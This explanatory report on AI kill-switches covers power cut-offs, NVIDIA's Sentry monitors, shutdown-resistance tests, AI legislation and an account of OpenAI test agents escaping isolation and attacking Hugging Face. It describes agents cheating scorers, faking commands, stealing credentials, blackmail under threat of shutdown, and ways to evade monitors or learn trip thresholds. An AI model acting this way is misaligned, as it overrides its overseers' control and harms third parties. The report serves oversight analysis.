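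A stop control therefore has to cut power between the last store of energy and the chips. In a room with two independent supplies, each with its own UPS, it has to interrupt both. An emergency power-off system normally disconnects the output of the UPS as well as the incoming supply, but a kill-switch added later might not.

Some racks also have their own batteries or large capacitors, so the last store of energy is inside the rack. The relay described earlier would not cut off this energy, because it interrupts the supply to the power shelves, not their output. A relay on the output side would have to interrupt a much larger current. At 415 volts, a common three-phase supply, a 120-kilowatt rack draws about 170 amps. On the bus bar, at about 50 volts, the same power requires 2,400 amps. This is direct current, which is harder to interrupt because the arc between the opening contacts doesn't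 die out by itself.

It is easier to command the power shelves to turn off their output, as NVIDIA's procedure for a coolant leak does. This avoids the need for enormous contacts, but it relies on the shelves' electronics and on the command reaching them. A cautious operator could use the command for speed and an upstream breaker as a backup. If the command failed, opening the breaker would leave the rack running only until its batteries were empty.

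### Nvidia Sentry

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, a control designed specifically for AI agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes it as a watchdog that runs on separate hardware from the agent and belongs to a set of products that includes OpenShell, which confines agents in software. NVIDIA cited reports of agents escaping test environments as one reason for the project. It also said that agents may stray for ordinary reasons, such as a bug, a missing tool or a blocked action that they try to get around.

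The design runs the model on Rubin GPUs and the agent's harness, the software around the model, on Vera CPUs inside OpenShell. Sentry runs on a third kind of chip, a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), which according to NVIDIA (2026) sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model.

OpenShell is the first barrier. It permits nothing by default, and the operator adds the files, tools and network connections that the agent needs, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Sentry watches the agent in several ways in case it gets past OpenShell.

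One component, Tower, sits between the agent and everything outside it and inspects traffic in both directions. According to a summary attached to NVIDIA's post, Tower decrypts the traffic and compares each request with the operator's rules. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry can also check the agent's identity and control its access to data, tools and outside services. Such checks improve on counting bytes, because a rule can forbid a destination or an action even if the message is only a few words long.

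Another component, Argus, runs on the DPU and reads the host's memory directly. It identifies which version of Linux the host is running, then uses a map of that version to find the list of running programs. NVIDIA says Argus can detect an unapproved program or library, or a command shell opened for someone outside. Argus doesn't rely on reports from the host, so a compromised host can't avoid detection simply by sending a false report.

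An attacker who controls the operating system can change what is in the host's memory, so NVIDIA slightly overstates the case when it calls that memory "the authoritative source of truth". The attacker might, for example, remove a hostile program from the list where Argus expects to find it. Argus also checks the programs' files against known fingerprints and looks for unusual behaviour, which makes such tricks harder, but the attacker can still tamper with what Argus measures.

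A third component, Vault, controls access to files. It makes storage elsewhere on the network look like a local drive, so each attempt to open, read or change a file has to pass through the DPU. If the model's weights are on such a drive, Vault could stop an unapproved program from copying them. It would not control access to files already in the host's memory or on an actual local drive.

NVIDIA also describes AI classifiers that look for changes in an agent's behaviour. The rules can specify exactly which server an agent may contact, but they can't easily determine whether an email is fraudulent. That judgement requires a behavioural detector, which will sometimes be wrong, and NVIDIA's press release gives no error rates.

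### What a quarantine does

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payroll program, and the agent tries to send the payroll to an unfamiliar server. The request reaches the DPU, which has no rule permitting it. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry can block the request or interrupt all of the agent's communication. Without its connection to the model, the harness receives no further instructions.

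None of this cuts power to the GPUs running the model, so they can keep answering other agents, and someone could restart the same agent on a machine without Sentry. A script that the agent had already started might also keep running on the CPU until OpenShell or an administrator ended it, although it would have difficulty sending anything out through the DPU. A quarantine is closest to what Guillotine calls "severed", but it applies to one agent rather than to the model. Gulf News's description of Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch is about right.

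In many incidents, an operator would want to quarantine only the affected agent. If one customer's agent is deleting files, there's little reason to stop a rack that serves thousands of others. Quarantine is much less useful if the model itself is the problem, because every agent that uses the model might need to be quarantined. It also wouldn't stop a training run, since a model in training may do harm without any agent harness on a Vera CPU.

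NVIDIA claims Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary. The NVIDIA press release of 21 October 2026 repeats the figure but does not describe a test, the number of trials or when timing starts. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) attributes the claim to the company and reports no independent measurement. Hardwareluxx leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise all unwanted behaviour.

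If Tower holds each request until it has checked it, a forbidden request never leaves, so it hardly matters whether the quarantine takes two milliseconds or twenty. If a classifier examines traffic as it passes, the request has already left by the time it is detected. NVIDIA says the DPU can enforce rules on up to 800 gigabits a second. At that rate, 500 megabytes could leave in five milliseconds. The summary of NVIDIA's post mentions both arrangements for the classifiers, so an operator would have to know which one was in use.

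A fair test would run agents that try to get past Sentry, including some that control the host, and count the forbidden actions that succeed. It would also count how often Sentry interrupts legitimate work. Outsiders can already examine OpenShell, which is open source. Independent testing of Sentry is more expensive because it needs supported hardware.

NVIDIA called the whole design "now available" in its October release, but added in the small print that many of the products and features are still at various stages and that it will offer them "when-and-if-available". A reference architecture is also a plan for customers and manufacturers to build from, so its release doesn't mean that many data centres are running Sentry. The Spanish banks BBVA and Santander, for example, are exploring the design.

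Sentry is consistent with NVIDIA's earlier opposition to kill-switches in its chips. As Hardwareluxx points out, the control is on a separate DPU, not in the GPU, and the operator writes the rules. But NVIDIA supplies both the GPU and the DPU that supervises it. A shared design error, or a stolen key that NVIDIA uses to sign firmware for both, could compromise both at once.

ServiceNow, a business software company, has connected its permission system to OpenShell and Sentry. NVIDIA says this lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. This is slower than the automatic quarantine, but it covers cases where a person wants to stop an agent that hasn't broken any rule.

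### What a sudden stop costs

Operators already slow large numbers of accelerators at short notice. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* describes how many of them install more machines than their power supply could run at full load, and use power caps to cut the rare peaks. *Lit Silicon* (2025) adds that caps can also limit the power swings that training causes. Power capping is good evidence that a command can reach a whole cluster, but weaker evidence that a command can stop one, because capped chips keep working and drawing power.

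The cost of stopping a training run depends mostly on when the job last saved its progress. Suppose a run uses 16,000 GPUs and saves every 30 minutes. A sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,000 GPU-hours. If restarting takes half an hour, that uses another 8,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is $36,000.

Large training runs break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted about once every three hours, and a developer who can recover from that many faults can recover from a monthly test of the kill-switch. Stopping a whole building is more disruptive. Storage may lose data that was being written, some equipment won't come back on, and every customer loses service at once. Staff would also have to restart the cooling and the network before the servers.

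A warning of a minute or two, as in a category 1 stop, would let most jobs save their progress before they stop. This is the better choice for tests and for alarms that may be false, but the operator should cut the network before giving the warning, in case the agent is hostile.

### What happens to the grid

Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, they briefly produce more power than anyone is using, and the surplus makes them spin faster. The grid's frequency rises until they reduce their output. At first, it rises at a rate of about

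f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load, S is the total capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output.

Suppose a 1-gigawatt data centre stops instantly on a 60-hertz grid with 100 gigawatts of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds. The frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.075 hertz per second, which leaves the generators several seconds to respond. On an isolated grid a tenth of that size, it would rise ten times as fast. The voltage near the site would also jump, and nearby equipment might disconnect to protect itself.

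A kill-switch that stops a very large site at once could endanger the power grid, and a single signal that stops several sites in the same region is a greater risk. A false alarm or forged command could then cause trouble far outside the data centres, which is a good reason to give each site its own trigger. A kill-switch on one rack poses no danger to the grid, since it would take more than 8,000 racks at 120 kilowatts each to make up a gigawatt.

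The operator can avoid most of the disturbance to the power grid by stopping in two steps. It first cuts the network, which takes effect at once and barely changes the power draw. It then switches off the racks in groups over ten minutes, so that a one-gigawatt load falls by about 1.7 megawatts a second. The model keeps computing for a few of those minutes, but it can't reach anyone outside. The slower schedule is harder to justify if the danger is that staff inside the building are helping the model.

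Backup batteries let a data centre leave the grid without stopping. If the voltage dips, the UPS may move the whole load to batteries and then to generators. The grid loses the load as suddenly as it would in a shutdown, but the computers keep running. A government or grid operator that disconnected a data centre from outside would therefore not stop any model, at least until the generators ran out of fuel.

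### How an outsider could check that a site is off

A regulator or another country might want proof that a data centre has stopped running. Its failure to answer messages proves very little, because a data centre that is still running but disconnected from the network can't answer either.

Power draw is a better sign of whether chips have stopped. Checking that a chip is doing nothing is simpler than working out what it is doing, because the inspector doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that identifying the work from power draw is difficult when a government is trying to hide it. A meter on the grid connection is not enough, since the site may have generators. But a 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn roughly 25,000 litres an hour, and someone would probably notice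 that much fuel being delivered.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A 120-kilowatt rack needs about 2.9 litres of cooling water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through. An inspector can therefore estimate a building's power use from the water's flow rate and its temperature on entering and leaving, without touching a computer. From farther away, an infrared camera could show whether the cooling equipment on the roof was warm, though the water and concrete would stay warm for some time after a shutdown.

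These methods work well for a whole site but badly for the last few racks. A meter built for 100 megawatts and accurate to 1 percent of its range could miss 1 megawatt, enough to run eight racks with 576 GPUs in total. An owner could also hide a few racks' power use among that of lights, pumps and storage. A generator running one rack would burn only about 30 litres of diesel an hour, which nobody would notice.

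Inspectors inside the building could close most of this gap by putting a smaller meter on each row, or by opening the breakers themselves and sealing them. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspections need no new technology and could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The count matters because a building can be without power while its trays run somewhere else.

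Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. They note that even moderately small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips, could matter if training is spread over several sites. An inspector who had confirmed that every declared site was off would still need to know how many chips the owner had not declared.

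## What model tests and real incidents show

### Tests of shutdown resistance

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether leading language models would accept a shutdown. Each model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

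They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also questions whether such tests support the much stronger claim that future systems will probably resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to a catastrophe.

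A model may resist shutdown because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, because it gave the instruction to answer questions more weight than the later warning, or because it has learned to preserve itself. These causes are hard to distinguish in the test because a model would avoid the script whether it was trying to finish the questions or to stay on.

Researchers could separate them by scheduling the shutdown after the last question, when the model has nothing left to finish. They could also replace the warning with a direct request to stop and a good reason for it. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the existing tests from situations where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

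The Indian Express (2026) mentions other research from 2025, in which Anthropic claimed that its top model at the time would resort to blackmail and deception if something threatened its "self-preservation". This looks less like a misread instruction, although a model that uses blackmail to stay on may also be protecting an unfinished task.

The Palisade tests bear only indirectly on hardware, because the shutdown mechanism was a script on a computer that the model was using. A model that gets around a script may have no way to get around a relay. The tests measure whether a model will exploit a weak shutdown mechanism. Even a low rate of resistance matters if an operator relies on software alone. If one agent in a thousand ignores the shutdown command and the operator runs 20,000 agents, about 20 keep running.

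### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

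The agents got around the isolation through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They used it first as a message board and then as a route to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat.

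Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

These are the main events in OpenAI's account and METR's, with times in UTC:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about scanning of the internal network. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
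| 5 July | Agents have overloaded the package server. Responders discover that somebody has taken control of it, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach an outside website. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shares them. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals internal data to an agent for the first time. |
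| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual account activity inside OpenAI. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents may have carried out the attack. |

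### Which metric could have tripped

A power meter or a count of operations would almost certainly not have detected the attack. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and those attacking Hugging Face ran on the same models as those doing their assigned work. A watchdog would also have shown every machine as healthy.

The destination of network traffic was the best early signal. An alarm on the first connection to a forbidden site would have gone off at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face lost any data. A limit on traffic volume probably wouldn't have caught that connection, because opening one web page takes very little data. The package server had legitimate reasons to contact the outside world, so the monitor would have needed a list of the sites the server was allowed to reach.

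Activity on the package server was another warning. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the time OpenAI copied that part of the server, it held about 20 million entries. METR's impression was that fewer than 5 percent of the entries other than messages looked like ordinary use. Activity should therefore have eventually exceeded a limit set at a few times the normal rate, though perhaps not in the first few hours.

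OpenAI favours a behavioural metric and has expanded a system in which an AI model checks the agents' written reasoning for signs of deception, theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because METR found that the agents were often explicit about cheating. But OpenAI made this claim with hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate.

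Anthropic's results are a reason for caution about such monitors. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every run, caught eight in every run, and caught the other 12 in only some runs. A single check would therefore catch between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks on average, so an automatic switch that depended on one check would miss most of them.

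The records that a monitor reads may also be false. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts contained at least one faked command, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These cases were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, which helps OpenAI's monitor, but agents that knew about the monitor might behave differently. A sensor on the network cable would be harder to fool this way because it doesn't rely on the agent's own records.

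### How a group of agents could learn a threshold

The Indian Express raises the possibility that future AI systems could learn to dismantle a kill-switch by sharing information, as the agents did on their message board. METR's findings make this worry more concrete. To find out how the scorer worked, some agents set up small programs that would send information to the board after their own runs had ended. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to try experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing the test.

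The same method would work against an automatic trip. A lone agent that sets off the switch learns nothing because it stops, but a group can sacrifice a few members, note which readings set off the switch, and keep the rest below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret is therefore much less useful against hundreds of cooperating agents than against one. The operator would do better to stop the whole group after the first unexplained trip.

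These sacrifices fit a learned drive to succeed at tasks, extended to the group, better than they fit self-preservation. An agent that cared mainly about its own survival would not volunteer to crash its own run. The evidence is limited because these agents had little to lose. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and it can't rule out that some of that analysis was misleading.

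### Noticing, deciding and stopping

Hugging Face first lost data at 04:38 on 11 July. The alarm that led OpenAI to act came 8 days and 7 hours later, on 19 July, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. A switch that acted instantly on the alarm would not have helped Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out six days earlier.

However, OpenAI had noticed something much sooner, when the alarm went off on 27 June. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test that was using the package server as a message board, but they decided to let the test continue. Hacking tests often look like attacks, which may be why the alarm didn't seem urgent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

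The events of early July show that a stop achieves little if nobody fixes the cause. OpenAI took the package server offline, closed the flaw it had found, erased the message board by rebuilding the server, and resumed testing. METR's records of the new runs begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. Agents were on the internet about three hours later and had a new message board by the end of the next day. A latch would have helped only if whoever reset it had recognised the agents' cooperation as part of the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know the significance of that cooperation at the time.

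OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This applies the idea behind fail-safe polarity to people, because they now stop when in doubt. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alarm, and Axios reports that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems.

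Because part of the response was slower, agents had time to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores in the five and a half hours after the alarm of 19 July. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Agents also took control of one of the servers that the test environment ran on. An automatic network cut at 12:03 would probably have prevented most of this.

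Finding everything that used the research model took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work on that family of models, but they later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Cutting power to the whole building would have avoided the search, but it would also have stopped everyone else's work there.

The incident is strong evidence that a good switch is useless if the alarm comes late or somebody dismisses it. It is much weaker evidence about whether hardware would have stopped the agents more reliably than software, because OpenAI's responders seem to have ended the tests with ordinary commands, and the agents were mainly trying to cheat the scorer, not to stay on. But agents with control of a server and credentials for its monitoring would have been in a good position to interfere with a software stop, which is the best argument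 from the incident for a separate hardware path.

One case also can't show how often such things happen. The models lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. OpenAI is the main source for when it noticed and what it did, because its investigation and the events after 13 July were outside METR's remit.

### What a power cut would have stopped

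Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day. If OpenAI had cut the power to every machine running the two models, the agents would have taken no further actions.

| Power cut at the end of | Actions prevented | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 13,834 | 79% |
| 10 July | 12,699 | 72% |
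| 11 July | 5,022 | 29% |
| 12 July | 1,130 | 6% |

These figures cover only what Hugging Face could recover. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it worked from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The figures also count every action equally, although stealing one important key can matter more than a thousand failed attempts.

Shutting off the models at the end of 10 July would have prevented the break-in. A day later, agents already had keys to Hugging Face's private network and code. Shutting them off then would still have protected some of the code, which agents downloaded on 13 July, but Hugging Face would have had to replace every stolen key. Agents had also installed a program on its servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and it would have kept running after the shutdown but received no commands.

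Something close to a partial shutdown happened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including several that were coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. Stopping those coordinators wasn't enough because the others could read the same message board and continue the work.

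Agents can also leave behind data that later agents can use. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. An operator who cuts the power therefore has to clean up the storage before restarting anything, even with another model.

### Copies, published models and replaceable parts

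Shutting down OpenAI's accelerators could have ended the whole attack because the models were running on them. The agents also used hijacked machines elsewhere to relay messages and run programs, but those machines would have had no model to direct them after a shutdown. OpenAI describes the agents taking Hugging Face's data and code, but does not describe them copying their own models out.

If an agent had copied its model to another company's servers, OpenAI's switch would have stopped only the original. The second company would need its own switch, and would have to know that it was running the copy. Openly released models are harder still to shut down, because anyone may have downloaded them and the developer has no list of the machines running them. A switch can protect the users of one data centre from one running copy, but it can't withdraw the model.

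An agent's harness can also keep running after the model it was using is shut off. In USA Today, Nguyen argues that a model without its harness can't be "rogue", because the harness supplies its memory and personality. OpenAI's later tests partly support him. With the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses in its products, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But training mattered too. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had increasingly taught it to probe its surroundings for shortcuts. If a harness switched to another company's model, that model might therefore be less prone to such behavior.

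One way to stop a harness that can change models is to take away its access to everything else. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for an entire company account. Hugging Face's lockout worked similarly, and some of the remaining agents responded by waiting for their access to return. This approach fails if the agent has credentials nobody knows about, like the 14 an agent found in a public dataset.

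Responders also have to identify whose AI is responsible before they know whose switch to use. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and only on 20 July did OpenAI find evidence that its own agents were involved. Identifying the attacker was also a central difficulty in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

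### When the AI has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could carry out alone and quickly against a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world. He finds none of them reliable.

The most violent option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may well have similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people would also need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could mistake the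 explosions for a first strike.

Nguyen's last resort against a harness that moves between computers is to shut down the internet, but this may not work either. The most practical target may be the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the physical network would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet.

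Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. He calls this speculative and warns that such programs could themselves get out of control.

These findings count against relying on a global kill-switch, but not against local ones. Vermeer left out cutting the power to data centres because he was looking for options with global reach. If officials can identify the machines involved, he thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres, or even a region, would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. He also told USA Today that stopping a single building can be easy.

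A local switch is meant for the period before an AI spreads, while one operator still controls every machine that holds a copy. Vermeer concludes that preventing the global scenario is of "paramount importance", which makes this period more valuable. But the period may be short. In July 2026, just over three days passed between OpenAI's agents first connecting to the internet and first stealing data from Hugging Face.

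## Laws, official guidance and the dispute over who controls the switch

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to settle in advance who has the right to stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed, and Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has a similar aim. An executive order in California raises the question of whether the state should require a kill-switch. The European Union already has a stop-button rule in Article 14 of its AI Act.

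| Measure | Who must be able to stop a system | Who decides on a stop | Does it require hardware? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large commercial AI companies | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | No | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies selling advanced models | The company | Not in Kennedy's description | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September 2026 |
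| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Recommendations due 16 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of "high-risk" systems | The person overseeing the system | No | Enacted |

### What the House bill would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the attack "the breach behind the bill". But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The sponsors evidently already had a text, and the attack strengthened their case for it.

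The bill would cover an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If officials counted each model separately, a developer could release its most powerful model in January and run it until the end of the year before the law applied. A model still in training has earned nothing, so it probably wouldn't be covered either. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and could close such gaps.

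Each covered company would have to maintain a "technical capability" to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

Ordinary software commands can do all of these, so a company could comply without changing any hardware. A relay on a rack's power supply could do the first and last, but it can't suspend one customer without disconnecting the others.

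A company could meet the bill's shutdown requirement with only a software stop, which an AI could disable. This is a weakness because the emergencies the bill defines include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. The department could fix this in its rules by requiring at least one method that works from outside the machines running the model.

Under the bill's timetable, companies might need a working switch three months before they received any official advice on how to build one. The mandatory rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the department would have up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

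The bill does not require a company to test its switch. Nobody had to test Deepwater Horizon's dead-man system either, and both of its control units had hidden faults. The department could require tests in its rules and would have powers to investigate, but a law about emergency shutdowns ought to require testing from the start. Another clause excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair when the company finds the defect in a drill, but as written the clause might also excuse a switch that failed in a real emergency.

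The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to an earlier version. Ma and Forzani's throttling circuits would fit this approach, although a company could get a similar effect by assigning fewer servers to the model.

### When the government could order a stop

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that the government would not get a universal switch or direct access to the company's servers.

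First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

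The last two are very broad. If a company asks an agent to repair a program and the agent deletes the test that the program keeps failing, the incident might qualify because the agent's developer did not intend that goal, even if the only harm was a few hours of lost work. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of "concerning" incidents, some of which involved agents covering up mistakes, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Hiding a mistake from a monitor might also count.

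A broad definition lets the government act before anybody is hurt, but it also means an official looking for an excuse to stop a particular company's model could usually find one. The main protection is that any action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court.

The definition is surprisingly narrow in one respect. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers other structured testing, which the bill does not limit to controlled environments. OpenAI had also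 not released the model involved, which Broadband Breakfast identifies as another difficulty. Because the bill's supporters cite this attack to defend it, the bill should clearly cover a similar one.

The bill's rules would suit a dangerous model that stays in service for weeks, but they are also too slow for a fast attack. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but OpenAI's agents stole data just over three days after first reaching the internet. The company would then have to obey an order "as soon as practicable", which could mean minutes or days. In a fast attack, the company would have to act before telling the government, but the bill itself does not require it to stop a model without an order.

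Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of that. The Attorney General could also go to court, which might worry a very large company more than the fine.

After a stop, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill doesn't mention the working memory in the accelerators, so a company could comply by cutting the power and still lose the evidence that Guillotine's pause would save.

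Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session between the November election and 3 January, when new members take office. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, also supports requiring a kill-switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee.

### The Senate bill and its critics

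Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, describes his bill as a condition of selling advanced AI in the United States. Sellers would have to give each model a kill-switch but would decide when to use it, Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. This removes the risk of a government ordering a stop for political reasons, but it leaves the decision with the people who would lose the most money by stopping.

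On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The failed request doesn't prevent a later vote, so the New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* overstates the outcome when it describes the bill as "officially killed".

Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill-switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

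The House bill's thresholds partly address Paul's objection, since few prescription tools earn $500 million a year. But a small tool may send its questions to a large company's model, and stopping that model would stop the tool too, even if the bill doesn't require the tool to have a switch.

A third bill, the Frontier Act, would let the government step in earlier. If a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would suit a training run that looks dangerous before the model has any customers. But a company would have more room to dispute the order, because a predicted catastrophe is harder to prove than an incident that has already happened.

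### California, Oregon and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His executive order of 18 September 2026 revived the idea without making it compulsory, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

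Newsom said that "kill switch" means "a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. State agencies therefore had until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require one. In the order, Newsom also asks experts to assess whether a switch is technically feasible and would work, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

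Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as experts in technology, policy and governance. It mentions no background in chip design or power engineering, but says they will consult technical researchers. They will need that advice because the engineering difference between a software command and a relay greatly affects what a law achieves.

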